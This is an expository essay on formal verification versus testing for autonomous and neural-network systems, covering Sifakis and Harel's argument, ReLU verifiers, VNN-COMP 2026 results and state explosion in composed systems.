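# Why complete models of learned and complex systems are hard to build, and what validation relies on instead

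## What a system model is, and the argument that none can be had

In engineering, a model is a description of a system that is precise enough to reason about. Structural engineers use equations for load and stress, and designers of digital circuits use states and the transitions between them. A model lets engineers answer questions about a machine before it is built, and about situations that would be too slow or too dangerous to test. This matters most where failures must be very rare. In *System Design in the Era of IoT*, Joseph Sifakis (2018) writes that standards require an aircraft to be reliable enough to fail only about once in a billion hours, or roughly 114,000 years of continuous flight.

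Sifakis shared the 2007 Turing Award for developing model checking, a technique in which a program examines every state of a model. Since 2018 he has argued, partly with David Harel, that this approach fails for self-driving cars, smart power grids and other systems that contain neural networks or operate among people. They say nobody can write a faithful model of such a system and its surroundings, so engineers who want evidence about the whole have to simulate and test it.

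### The basic terms

In *Autonomics*, Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2019) describe a system as a set of components that work together towards common goals. The components that the developers design are called agents, and they also pursue their own goals. Objects are components used unchanged, such as a bought-in motor or camera. The system's environment is everything outside it that it might interact with. Their running example is a delivery vehicle for a factory yard, whose environment includes workers, machines, parcels and the website from which the vehicle downloads updates.

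A behaviour is one complete, step-by-step history of the system in its environment. A property is a statement that each behaviour either satisfies or breaks, such as "the vehicle never touches a person". Verification means reasoning over all the behaviours of a model to show that a property holds. Testing means running the system on chosen inputs and judging the results. The person or program that judges them is called the oracle. Simulation is testing in which a computed environment replaces some or all of the real one. In field testing, engineers observe the real system in its real environment, before or during deployment. Validation is the broadest term and means gathering evidence, by any method, that the real system does what people need it to do in use.

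Definitions of verification vary. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024), written for a working group of the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society, counts testing as one way to verify. Sifakis separates testing from verification because only verification aims to be exhaustive, and his argument makes sense only under that narrower definition.

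### A traffic light with six states

Take a crossing of two roads, A and B, and a controller with six states:

| State | Road A | Road B | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | green | red | stays in 1 until a car waits on road B, then 2 |
| 2 | yellow | red | 3 |
| 3 | red | red | 4 |
| 4 | red | green | stays in 4 until a car waits on road A, then 5 |
| 5 | red | yellow | 6 |
| 6 | red | red | 1 |

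States 3 and 6 show the same lights but differ in the controller's memory, which records which road gets green next. Three colours on each road and two memory values make eighteen conceivable states, and in two of them both roads have green. Can the controller ever reach either of these?

We can find out by starting in state 1 and listing every state that can follow, whatever the cars do. State 1 can repeat or lead to state 2, which leads to state 3, and so on to state 6, which leads back to state 1. The list is then complete, and none of its six states has green on both roads. Checking these six states therefore shows that "never both green" holds for all of the model's infinitely many behaviours, whatever the traffic and however long the run.

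Suppose a tester who has never seen the table is given the finished controller. She feeds it car arrivals for a week and never sees both lights green at once. This shows only that it didn't happen that week, with those arrivals. But suppose the software also counts its cycles up to 65,535, and a programming error turns both lights green when the counter rolls over to zero. At one cycle a minute, that happens after about forty-five days. Seeing it once would refute the claim that both lights are never green together, but no number of weeks without it would prove the claim. (A model that included the counter would have 6 × 65,536 = 393,216 states, which a computer can check in seconds.) Sifakis (2023) states the general rule in *Testing System Intelligence*, which is that testing can falsify a property about all states or all runs but cannot prove it. Testing can prove that something is possible,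 because a single run in which road B gets a green light shows that it can.

The tester has one advantage, because she works with the real box and its relays, while the six-state proof is about a table. Suppose a relay's contacts weld shut, so that road A's green lamp stays on after the controller has ordered it off. Road B then gets its green in state 4, and drivers on both roads see green at once. The proof contains no mistake, but the property fails because the real crossing has a behaviour that the model lacks.

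Let B(S) be the behaviours of the real system, B(M) those of the model (both in the same vocabulary, here the colours of the lamps), and P the behaviours that satisfy the property. Verification establishes that every behaviour of the model satisfies the property, or B(M) ⊆ P. The engineer wants to know that B(S) ⊆ P. To infer this from the verification, she needs B(S) ⊆ B(M), meaning that **every behaviour of the system must also be a behaviour of the model**. Extra behaviours in the model don't invalidate a proof, though they can cause a false alarm if one of them violates a property that the real system satisfies. But if the model lacks one of the system's behaviours, the proof doesn't cover that behaviour, which may violate the property.

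In 2018, Sifakis stated the condition the other way round, calling a model faithful if whatever holds of the real system also holds of the model. For "never" properties, this is the converse of what a proof needs, and the table satisfies it despite the welded relay. Every run of the table is also a possible run of the faulty crossing, so whatever never happens at the crossing never happens in the table either. His demands on a model are better than his definition. He starts from a nominal model, which describes software running on its hardware, and wants engineers to add failures, attacks and other critical events until it describes the system under every condition that could compromise it. The welded relay belongs among these additions. He would also include the flaw that researchers had recently discovered in Intel's processors, which few designers of software for those chips would have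 thought of.

### Global models, component models and world models

The proof that Sifakis and Harel have in mind requires a global model, which describes every relevant behaviour of the whole system as it interacts with its environment. A component model describes one part, under assumptions about what the rest will do. The traffic-light table models one component of a town's traffic. A global model would also describe the drivers, including those who run red lights.

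A "world model" is different from a system model, though the similar names cause confusion. An agent that plans ahead uses a world model, a picture of its own surroundings, to predict what its actions will lead to. *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development* (Sifakis and Harel, 2022) describes how this works in a self-driving car. Perception, usually a neural network, picks out the vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights nearby. A function that the paper calls reflection turns these into variables such as position and speed. The car then uses those variables to choose its goals and plan its manoeuvres, in a cycle that may last a tenth of a second.

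An agent's world model is part of the system, and it can be wrong. Sifakis and Harel mention a report of an autopilot that mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light, so the car's world model contained a traffic light that did not exist. A global model of that car would have to include the moon, the mistake, and how the car responded. An excellent world model may therefore make a car drive better without giving its engineers a basis for proving that it drives safely. They would also want to verify that the agent's world model matches its surroundings, but Leahy and colleagues find it unclear how anyone would do that.

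### The argument in four premises

Sifakis and his co-authors do not set their argument out in numbered steps. Assembled from five papers, it comes to this:

1. A proof about a whole system needs a faithful global model of the system and its environment.
2. Learned components (parts, usually neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training data and not from written rules) yield no usable model.
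3. Models of the parts do not combine into a tractable model of the whole.
4. Nobody can fully write down an open environment or an informal requirement.

*Conclusion:* for validating the whole system, only simulation and testing remain.

Premise 1 is a claim about proof as engineers practise it now, not simply a consequence of what verification means. Sifakis and Harel suggest that correct-by-construction techniques might build a system so that it has the desired property, without an explicit model of the whole. There are modest precedents, such as client-server architectures, which Sifakis notes guarantee certain properties of transactions for any number of clients. Nobody has such a technique for a self-driving car, and Sifakis and Harel present this as a hope.

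Sifakis has given two different reasons for premise 2. In 2018 he wrote that developers do not build a network from requirements. No one has ever specified how a dog looks different from a cat, so there is nothing to verify the network against. In 2023 he accepted that engineers could in theory extract a model of a network's behaviour, since they know its structure and the arithmetic of each node, but he argued that the non-linear functions in the nodes and the complexity of the connections make this impractical. The first reason concerns the missing property P, and the second concerns the missing model M. Even a perfect method of analysing networks would therefore supply only M, and P would still be missing.

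Premise 3 starts from the fact that the number of possible states multiplies as components are combined. A town with twenty independent crossings of six states each has 6²⁰ combined states, about 3.7 quadrillion. Sifakis reports that, despite intensive research, nobody has found a practical automatic way to avoid checking these combinations by verifying each crossing alone and inferring how the whole town behaves.

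Premise 4 makes two claims, one about environments and one about requirements. Leahy and colleagues independently support the first, observing that engineers cannot model aspects of the surroundings that they do not know about, and can only rely on expectations of what might happen. The second is easiest to see in a list of twenty-eight competencies for self-driving cars that Sifakis takes from the California PATH project, which includes "Navigate Roundabouts" and "Respond to Citizens Directing Traffic After a Crash". To verify the latter competency, somebody would first have to define a citizen directing traffic in terms of physical quantities, discrete events and the geometry of the street.

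People recognize some requirements only after the system has violated them. Harel and colleagues imagine that their factory vehicle repeats its route so precisely that it wears out the grass. The vehicle may satisfy every goal on the original list and still leave its owners unhappy, because nobody thought to write a requirement about grass. They also ask whether a simple valet-parking robot would discover a child forgotten in the car or a pet asleep underneath it, and what it would do next.

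The strength of premise 4 depends on where the system operates. Sifakis and Harel grant that a car confined to a fenced-off area meets far fewer situations, and that its operators can install instruments in the area to help the car perceive them.

Premises 2, 3 and 4 each give a separate reason why the global model is missing, so refuting one of them does not overturn the conclusion. Harel and colleagues similarly say that many of the difficulties would remain even if researchers solved all of machine learning's open problems, or if developers did without it altogether. Overturning the conclusion requires either rejecting premise 1 or answering all three of the others for the system at hand.

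### From 2018 to 2026

The 2018 paper already contains all four premises, but not the conclusion. Sifakis was writing about the "internet of things", in which networked devices would run factories, power grids and traffic with little human help. He concluded that designers should stop trying to guarantee trustworthiness at design time and rely instead on adaptive control, in which a controller monitors the system while it runs and steers it away from catastrophe. He paired this with what he called knowledge-based design, in which the designers know at every step which properties they have already established and which they are leaving to the controller.

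Unpredictable surroundings, already a main theme in 2018, were still the central concern a year later, and the difficulty of specifying what a system should do was now discussed at length too. Harel and colleagues treated simulation, testing and verification as methods that must complement each other, since none gives complete assurance. They confined verification to components and simplified models because the number of states explodes, but they described the first results on verifying neural networks as very promising.

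In 2022, Sifakis and Harel drew the strong conclusion that formal verification of the global properties of autonomous systems "is not feasible", and that simulation and testing are the only feasible way to validate an entire system, whether its developers build the agents from models or from data. Their additional argument from logic is that once a system may have any number of components, whether it satisfies a property is undecidable in many cases, even if each component has only finitely many states. This doesn't fully support their conclusion, because undecidability means that no single procedure settles every case in a class, and a particular system in the class may still have a proof. They also doubt that engineers will get autonomous systems to the aircraft standard of one failure in a billion hours, and suggest limiting the ambition of full autonomy and dividing the work between people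 and machines.

In 2023 Sifakis extended the argument to any system containing a neural network, including language models, and compared what testing can show for different systems. A flight controller has a mathematical model that engineers can use to choose tests, and he regards the resulting evidence as conclusive. For image classifiers and simulated self-driving systems, he put a question mark after "Statistical evidence" because nobody has a sound method for sampling images or driving scenarios. For ChatGPT, he wrote that there is no objective evidence, since nobody can state precisely which answers count as correct. The 2022 argument had left testing as the alternative to proof, but a year later he doubted whether language models could be rigorously tested.

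Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, develops that doubt by distinguishing technical from non-technical systems. In a technical system, such as a chess program or an autopilot, a mathematical rule fixes which outputs are correct for a given input. The outputs of non-technical systems, of which language models are the main example, need interpretation before anyone can judge them. He also introduces cognitive properties, which depend on how an agent reaches a decision. An agent that asserts something false may be lying or merely ignorant, and an observer who sees only its outputs cannot tell which without access to what the agent knows. The four premises do not include this limit on testing.

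The paper also uses stronger language about proof, calling formal validation "impossible" where it was "not feasible" in 2022. Sifakis gives the same reasons he and Harel had already given: the components are complex, coordinating them is complex, and the agents present and the ways they interact constantly change. He offers no new theorem, so the stronger wording doesn't strengthen the argument.

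Neither Sifakis nor Harel recommends relying on tests alone. Their conclusion is about the system as a whole. For its parts, they advocate a hybrid design that combines learned components with components that engineers can model. Engineers would prove the modelled components correct on the assumption that the learned ones work, and add a trusted monitor that switches to a simpler, trusted system when something goes wrong. In 2026 Sifakis still wants to combine machine learning with explicit, symbolic knowledge. He thinks such knowledge might make up for some of the missing guarantees, but calls it a potential avenue, "not a proven solution".

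## Why a network's weights do not give a usable model of its behaviour

One objection to Premise 2 is that a trained network's weights already seem to give a complete model of it, one more exact than the equations structural engineers use. The network is a mathematical function, and its developers have every number in it. The traffic-light table failed because nobody had thought to include a welded relay, but the weights leave nothing out of the network. Anyone who has them can compute the output for any input.

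A complete description does exist, as the objection says, but verification also requires that somebody can work out from it whether a property holds. Chess has complete rules, yet nobody knows whether White can force a win. We could check the traffic light by listing its six states, but a network with only five inputs, each a 32-bit number, has 2¹⁶⁰ possible inputs, or about 10⁴⁸, which is too many to check one by one. We can test the network by computing its outputs for some of them, but to prove something about all of them we have to reason about the formula itself.

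### A network with two units

Many networks use a unit called a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. In symbols, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Take a network with two such units:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), with x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1.

The simplest way to find an upper bound on f is to carry intervals through the network. Each of the two differences lies between −1 and 1, so each unit outputs a value between 0 and 1, and f is at most 2.

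In fact, f never exceeds 1. The interval calculation allows both units to output 1 at once, which would require x₁ to be both larger and smaller than x₂. Splitting the problem into two cases gives the right bound. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second unit outputs 0 and f = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₁ < x₂, the first unit outputs 0 and f = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. This proves, for example, that f stays below 1.5. The interval bound of 2 is correct but too loose to prove that.

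The trouble is that a network with n units has up to 2ⁿ cases, because each unit is either on or off. For 300 units, that number has 91 digits. Many combinations never occur, just as "both on" never occurs in this example, but finding out which ones can occur also takes work.

Better bounds avoid some of the splitting. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) lies between z/2 and z/2 + 1/2. Let z = x₁ − x₂ be one unit's input, so that the other's is −z. When we add the two units' ranges, z/2 and −z/2 cancel, and f lies between 0 and 1. This range is exact, and we found it without splitting into cases because both units' bounds are written in terms of the same z. Many verifiers represent such links with a shape called a zonotope. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) defines it as a centre point plus a set of fixed vectors, each of which can be scaled by any number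 between −1 and 1.

Even these bounds are wider than necessary. When x₁ equals x₂, f is 0, but the calculated range still runs up to 1. This extra width carries over to the bounds on any later layer that uses f, and that layer's own calculation adds more, so the bounds on a deep network can become too wide to prove anything.

### How verifiers combine bounds and cases

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) states the general task of verification. Given a network Φ, a set X of inputs and a set S of unsafe outputs, a verifier tries to show that Φ(x) lies outside S for every x in X.

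A typical tool first looks for a counterexample, often by following the network's gradients towards a bad output. If it finds none, it propagates bounds through the layers, and if the bounds exclude S, the proof is finished. Otherwise the tool splits the problem into two cases, either by setting an undecided unit (one that could be on or off) to on in one case and off in the other, or by dividing an input's range in two. It then bounds each case separately. Narrower ranges give tighter bounds, and the tool keeps splitting only the unsettled cases. Once every unit is fixed as on or off, the network reduces to an ordinary linear function, and a linear-programming solver can decide the question exactly. Some tools give the solver the undecided units directly, as variables that must be 0 or 1.

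No known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* credits Guy Katz and colleagues (2017) with the proof that verification is NP-hard. Turning a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network shows why. The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "a or not b or c". With 1 for true and 0 for false, this clause fails only when a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0, and the unit ReLU(b − a − c) outputs 1 in that case and 0 in the other seven. With one such unit for each clause, the units add up to zero exactly when the choice satisfies every clause. Inputs could also take values between 0 and 1, so a separate output adds up x − ReLU(2x − 1) for every variable x, which gives zero only if each input is exactly 0 or 1.

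A satisfying choice is now an input for which both sums are zero. A method that could always quickly find such an input, or prove that none exists, could be used to quickly solve every 3-SAT puzzle and thousands of other problems that have no known fast method. Finding a counterexample is also no harder than those problems, because a linear-programming solver can quickly check a proposed pattern of on and off units. Finding a counterexample is therefore NP-complete for ReLU networks and linear properties.

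This result concerns the worst case, and particular networks may be easy. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* on a yearly contest whose problems include 100 networks built from 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables. Four tools answered all 100 correctly.

### Collision avoidance in 2017 and 2026

The best-known test problems in the field come from ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. In 2017 Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, an early solver for ReLU networks, and wrote ten properties for the ACAS Xu networks.

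There are 45 of these networks, each with 300 units in six layers and about 13,000 parameters. The five inputs describe the state of the aircraft, the five outputs are scores for the possible advisories, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score. A property might be that, for all distances, angles and speeds within certain ranges, "turn left" never has the lowest score. Four of the ten properties apply to all 45 networks and the other six apply to one network each, which makes 186 problems.

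Ladner and colleagues report that the original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and that some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 problems within a limit of 116 seconds each. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, took one to three seconds on each of the first 45. Faster hardware presumably explains part of the speedup. The properties hold in 139 cases, and the tools found inputs that violate them in the other 47.

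These proofs about learned components cover whole continuous ranges of inputs, but not the sensors that supply the inputs or the pilots who receive the advice.

### Results on larger networks

Thirteen tools entered VNN-COMP in 2026, and the organisers ran them on rented machines of equal cost. Tools gained 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. The main track had 3,373 problems on 467 networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the problems (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Nearly a third of the problems were on tiny sentence classifiers, and the winner solved all of these. It solved 91% of the rest.

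The table gives the winner's results on some of the networks. For the image networks, the property is always that small changes to the pixels do not change the label.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
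| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,300 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The difficulty of a problem depends on more than the network's size. The winner solved all 18 problems on the largest network in the table, but some of them allow only a single pixel to change. It had much more trouble with the vision transformers, which are about two thousand times smaller. They use more complicated arithmetic than ReLU networks, and their problem set excluded images that a simple method could verify.

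Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 problems on those transformers. Ladner and colleagues do not explain how, and I would not rely on this result. The people who set the problems had removed every image for which they could find a counterexample, and they warn that the remaining problems may not reveal a faulty verifier. ACT gave incorrect results on ten problems elsewhere in the contest.

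No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign networks, which are the most relevant to driving. For 36 of the 45 problems, α,β-CROWN found a small change to the image that altered the classification.

SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry, searches for counterexamples and propagates bounds but never splits. It produced 544 proofs, compared with the winner's 1,982. Splitting does not explain the whole gap, because SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor.

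Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify. One such network labels 83.5% of the test images in the CIFAR-10 collection correctly. For 66.0% of the images, the verifier α,β-CROWN proved that the label stays correct when every colour value shifts by up to 2 steps out of 255. A wider version was more accurate, at 85.4%, but the proven share fell to 60.3%, and the verifier reached its 1,000-second limit on 14% of the images.

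The contestants vote on which sets of problems enter the main track, and several setters had filtered out easy problems, so none of these rates estimates how much anyone could prove about networks in general.

The verifiers are software and can have bugs themselves. Eight of the thirteen tools, including the winner, returned at least one wrong answer or a counterexample that failed the organisers' check. The winner had one such error. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its two developers had an AI coding assistant write it over two months. Ladner and colleagues hope the contest will eventually require tools to output proofs that a separate program could check.

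The weights are also not quite the complete model that the objection assumed, because the running network rounds its results at every step, in ways that depend on the software and hardware. Many verifiers instead reason about exact real numbers. Ladner and colleagues point out that a counterexample very close to the limit may count as valid under one implementation but not another. Similarly, a proof about the real-number function may not carry over to the network in use if the property only barely holds, though rounding hardly matters if it holds by a wide margin.

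### Properties that nobody can write down

Better algorithms would leave fewer verification problems unsolved, but they would not help verify a property that nobody can state. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, name scalability and specification as separate obstacles to verifying large models. Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020), in *Assured Autonomy*, also called the lack of unambiguous requirements a significant bottleneck.

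Engineers can specify that if a pedestrian detection network finds the pedestrian in a particular photograph, it must still find her when every colour value shifts by up to 2 steps. Here X contains every image within 2 steps of the photograph, and S contains every output that misses her. VNN-COMP has a similar problem set for a simplified object detector, in which at least one predicted box must still show the same object. The winner proved this in 66 of 72 cases.

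"The network finds every pedestrian" has the same form, with X as the set of all images that show a pedestrian. But nobody can define that set, just as nobody has specified how a dog looks different from a cat. Engineers can only collect and label photographs, which gives them some members of X.

Robustness proofs therefore cover small neighbourhoods around labelled images. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and a neighbourhood in which each value can change by up to 2 steps contains about one in 10⁵²⁵¹ of all possible images. Nearly all the other images are noise that no camera would produce, so this fraction alone means little. Engineers would like to cover every image a camera could produce, but they cannot define that set either.

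Some researchers have tried to describe more natural sets of images. Each problem in a set called MetaRoom is to check whether a classifier keeps recognising an indoor object while the camera moves. The best tools solved 99 of the 100 problems, but the movements are only on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre.

Another set uses a second trained network to generate the images. Given a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, it produces a camera image of a vehicle at that distance. The property to be proved is that the first network estimates the distance from the image correctly, within a margin. The best tools settled 20 of the 21 problems, proving the property in 8 and finding counterexamples in 12. This property is much closer to what a driver would care about. However, the proofs cover only images the generator can produce, and whether those include what a real camera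 will record has to be tested.

The sentence classifiers in the table have a similar gap. A language model turns a sentence and its paraphrases into points with 30 coordinates. The setters draw the smallest box around these points, and the property to prove is that a small classifier gives every point in the box the same label. A proof doesn't cover paraphrases that fall outside the box, and a counterexample inside it may not correspond to any sentence. Nobody verifies the language model that computes the coordinates.

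ACAS Xu largely avoids this difficulty because its inputs are physical quantities. An engineer can say which distances and speeds she means.

### Extracting a smaller model

So far the verifiers have checked one property at a time. Replacing the network with a smaller model that people can reason about, like the traffic-light table, would be more useful. As with the table, proofs about the smaller model apply to the network only if the model includes every behaviour the network can produce.

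Ali Arjomandbigdeli and Stanley Bak approximated a neural network controller that keeps a taxiing aircraft on course from camera images. They used a set of linear formulas, each for its own region of inputs, and added a margin for the error. Ladner and colleagues include in the contest a check of whether the network's output ever leaves that margin. Nine tools gave the same answers to all 60 problems, and the output stayed within the margin in 59. In those regions, an engineer can reason about a linear formula instead of the network.

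This is real model extraction, with a proof that the model is faithful to the network. The network has about 203,000 parameters but only four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two that control an image generator that replaces the camera. The result can't be used to estimate how many linear pieces a network that takes in raw images would need.

Mechanistic interpretability is a more ambitious approach, which tries to work out what algorithm a network's weights carry out. Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used it to shorten proofs about accuracy. As *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method, researchers write a program that takes the weights and an explanation of how the network works, and returns a lower bound on the network's accuracy. They try to get this bound as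 close as possible to the true accuracy while keeping the computation as short as they can.

Gross and colleagues tried this on small transformers that pick the largest of K numbers. Suppose each is a whole number from 0 to 63. Running the network on every input gives its exact accuracy, but takes about 17 million runs for K = 4 and about 10¹⁸ for K = 10. Now suppose researchers discover that the network pays more attention to larger numbers and copies the one that gets the most attention. They could then check the preference for larger numbers on 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs and the copying on 64 numbers, and put a bound on everything the explanation leaves out.

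Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that understanding a network makes proofs about it shorter, and that more faithful explanations give tighter bounds. But no network follows its explanation exactly. A worst-case proof must allow for all the small deviations adding up in the wrong direction, and this compounding was the main obstacle. The researchers also couldn't do much to shorten the part of the proof that covers the network's output after it attends to a number.

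Their transformers had a single attention layer and lacked other parts that practical language models have. As one remedy, they suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of typical behaviour. Such estimates may well be worth having, but they are not proofs. *Evaluating Explanations* lists two later papers that use the method, and describes the bounds as useful mainly for grading explanations.

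Work on real language models is still very local. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) takes findings about attention on a single input and certifies that they also hold in a small neighbourhood around that input. Its largest detailed test in the first layer covered 480 queries from five text samples on GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. Further tests extended the method to the second layer. Each certificate covers only where one layer directs its attention, so it does not establish what the model will write.

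The number of possible texts alone makes it hard to prove statements about what a model writes. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that a verifier with access only to inputs and outputs must, in the worst case, try every sequence. It recommends proving properties only about structured sets of inputs, such as those a finite-state machine can recognise, because a finite abstraction can then replace the full list.

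*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* also argues against the alternative of building the guarantee into training by limiting how much the output may change when the input changes a little. Such limits apply to the numerical encoding of words rather than the words themselves, they become looser with every layer, and they prevent the sharp shifts of attention that some tasks require.

### Is black-box testing all that remains?

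In 2023 Sifakis wrote that nobody can currently validate neural networks by reasoning, and that only black-box testing applies to them. In black-box testing, the tester has access only to the system's inputs and outputs, and lacks the model that helps a white-box tester choose tests.

The claim about reasoning was already too strong when he made it. Researchers had been proving properties of the ACAS Xu networks for six years, and VNN-COMP had been running since 2020. The networks were small and the properties narrow, but the networks were learned components, and the proofs covered every input in the stated ranges.

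Testers can use the weights as a model, so the claim about black-box testing is also too strong. VNN-COMP results allow a rough comparison of testing with and without the weights. The entry SobolBox treats each network as a black box and looks for violations by sampling inputs, while SuperSimple uses the network's gradients. On the sentence classifiers, which have 30 inputs, SobolBox found 203 of the 662 counterexamples and SuperSimple found all 662. On ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, SobolBox found 42 of 47 and SuperSimple found 38. So access to the weights does not always help, though it made a large difference on the problems with more inputs. Testers can also use the network's internals to record which neurons their tests activate.

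However, I think Sifakis is right about what matters most for a self-driving car's perception. Engineers can prove that a detector tolerates small changes to particular photographs, but no matter how fast the verifier is, they cannot prove that the detector finds pedestrians. They also have no way to convert a collection of such proofs into the failure rate that a standard like the one for aircraft requires.

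Large language models present both the specification problem and the scaling problem. Outsiders who can use a model only through its developer's interface also lack its weights, so they can only test it as a black box.

Premise 2 therefore holds only in a narrower form. Learned components that take in images or free text currently give no model from which anyone can prove the properties that matter in use, but small networks with a few physical inputs often do. Engineers therefore have some choice about where to use learning. They can verify a 300-unit network that receives distances and speeds, but if those distances come from a camera, another, much larger network usually has to extract them from the images first.

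## Why models of the parts do not add up to a model of the whole

Suppose researchers solved the camera problem, and engineers had an exact model they could reason about for every component of every car. Under Premise 3, they still could not combine those models into a usable model of the traffic. Under Premise 4, the street would still contain things that no component model covers, and nobody could write down everything people want from a car. Neither premise depends on machine learning, so both would apply even if programmers had written all of the cars' software by hand.

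### Ten vehicles

A very coarse description of a vehicle, with 20 positions along a road, 10 speeds and 5 manoeuvres, has 1,000 states. Any state of one vehicle can occur with any state of the others, so ten vehicles have 1,000¹⁰ = 10³⁰ joint states. A computer that checked a billion of them per second would need about 30 trillion years, and an eleventh vehicle would multiply that time by a thousand. Researchers call this growth state explosion. Treating the ten vehicles as interchangeable divides the number of joint states by at most 3.6 million, which still leaves about 3 × 10²³.

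How much the state explosion matters depends on the property being checked. If each of the ten vehicles has its own speed limiter, engineers can prove that none of them speeds by checking each vehicle's 1,000 states separately. Proving that no two vehicles collide is harder, because a vehicle that swerves to avoid one neighbour may hit another. Engineers could easily check all 45 pairs, at a million joint states each, but checking two vehicles on an empty road leaves out how the other eight would affect them.

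Harel, Kupferman and Vardi (2002) studied how hard it is to check an implementation against a specification when both consist of parts running in parallel. In almost all the cases they considered, the problem was exponentially harder than for a single sequential system, and they concluded that this increase cannot be avoided.

That is a result about the worst case. Edmund Clarke agrees that the explosion is unavoidable there, but he adds in *Model Checking and the Curse of Dimensionality* that better data structures and search methods now let engineers verify systems with astronomical numbers of states. One method is to represent sets of states with formulas. The formula "every vehicle is below 30 km/h" takes one line, however many joint states satisfy it. This works well when the reachable states form a regular pattern, so a count of 10³⁰ states does not by itself rule out verification.

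### Any number of vehicles

The number of vehicles in a city changes, so engineers want a proof that holds for any number. *Limits for automatic verification of finite-state concurrent systems* (Apt and Kozen, 1986) showed that no algorithm can produce such a proof in general.

Bloem, Jacobs and colleagues, in *Decidability in Parameterized Verification*, describe the usual way to prove such results, which uses a two-counter machine. This is a tiny computer with a finite list of instructions and two counters that start at zero. An instruction can add one to a counter, subtract one, or test whether it is zero. Despite this simplicity, no algorithm can decide for every such machine whether it will ever halt.

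A group of components can imitate the machine. One component, the controller, tracks the current instruction. Each of n other components holds an on/off mark for each counter, and a counter's value is the number of its marks that are on. No counter can rise above n in n steps, so n + 1 components are enough to imitate the machine's first n steps. The property "the controller never reaches the halt instruction" holds for every n exactly when the machine never halts. An algorithm that could verify all such systems would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

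Bloem and colleagues list several kinds of system for which the question is decidable because they have a cutoff, a size beyond which nothing new can go wrong. One example is a ring of identical components that pass around a token, which only marks which component's turn it is. For common kinds of property, the cutoff is between 2 and 5 components, so checking rings of up to five also settles the question for a ring of a million. If the token can carry a value, the question becomes undecidable again.

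A cutoff can also be too large to use. If components can react only to the fact that some other component is in a certain state, the cutoff is the number of states per component plus two. For the 1,000-state vehicle, the cutoff is 1,002 vehicles, which have 10³⁰⁰⁶ joint states. If engineers instead assume that no city will ever have more than ten million vehicles, the question becomes decidable, but there are still too many joint states to check.

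Decidability also depends on the kind of property. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually does. Bloem and colleagues report that, for components that broadcast to all the others, safety properties are decidable and liveness properties are not.

### Motion and switching

Cars also move continuously while their software switches between modes such as cruising and braking. *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1998) studies models that combine continuous change with switching between modes. In its water tank example, the question is whether the tank can overflow if the level falls by 2 to 4 cm per second with the valve in one position and rises by 1 to 3 cm per second with it in the other.

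They found an algorithm that answers such questions under two restrictions. The model may never compare two variables whose rates of change have different limits, and it must set a variable's value again whenever the limits on that variable's rate change. Removing either restriction makes the problem undecidable. It is undecidable even for a system of ordinary clocks plus one stopwatch, which is a clock that the system can pause.

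Two cars on a road violate both restrictions. When a car starts to brake, the limits on its speed change, but its position continues from where it was. The gap between the cars depends on two positions that change at different rates.

Engineers can often get round this by overestimating what the system might do. Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s and its brakes slow it by between 5 and 8 m/s². It will stop after 25 to 40 metres, so it will not reach a pedestrian standing 45 metres ahead, and nobody needs to compute exactly where it will stop. If she stands 30 metres ahead, the model may warn of a collision even though the real car would stop in time. Any model that allows behaviours the real system does not have can give false alarms like this.

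### A ladder of architectures

Sifakis and Harel rank architectures by how much about them can change. On each step of their ladder, a model has to describe more.

| Architecture | What can vary | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Static | nothing, since the number and positions of components are fixed | controllers wired to the equipment of a smart building |
| Parametric | the number of components, in a fixed pattern | a token ring |
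| Dynamic | components also appear and disappear during operation | clients of a server |
| Mobile | components also move | a mobile phone network |
| Self-organising | the rules for a component also depend on its place in a group | a platoon of self-driving vehicles |

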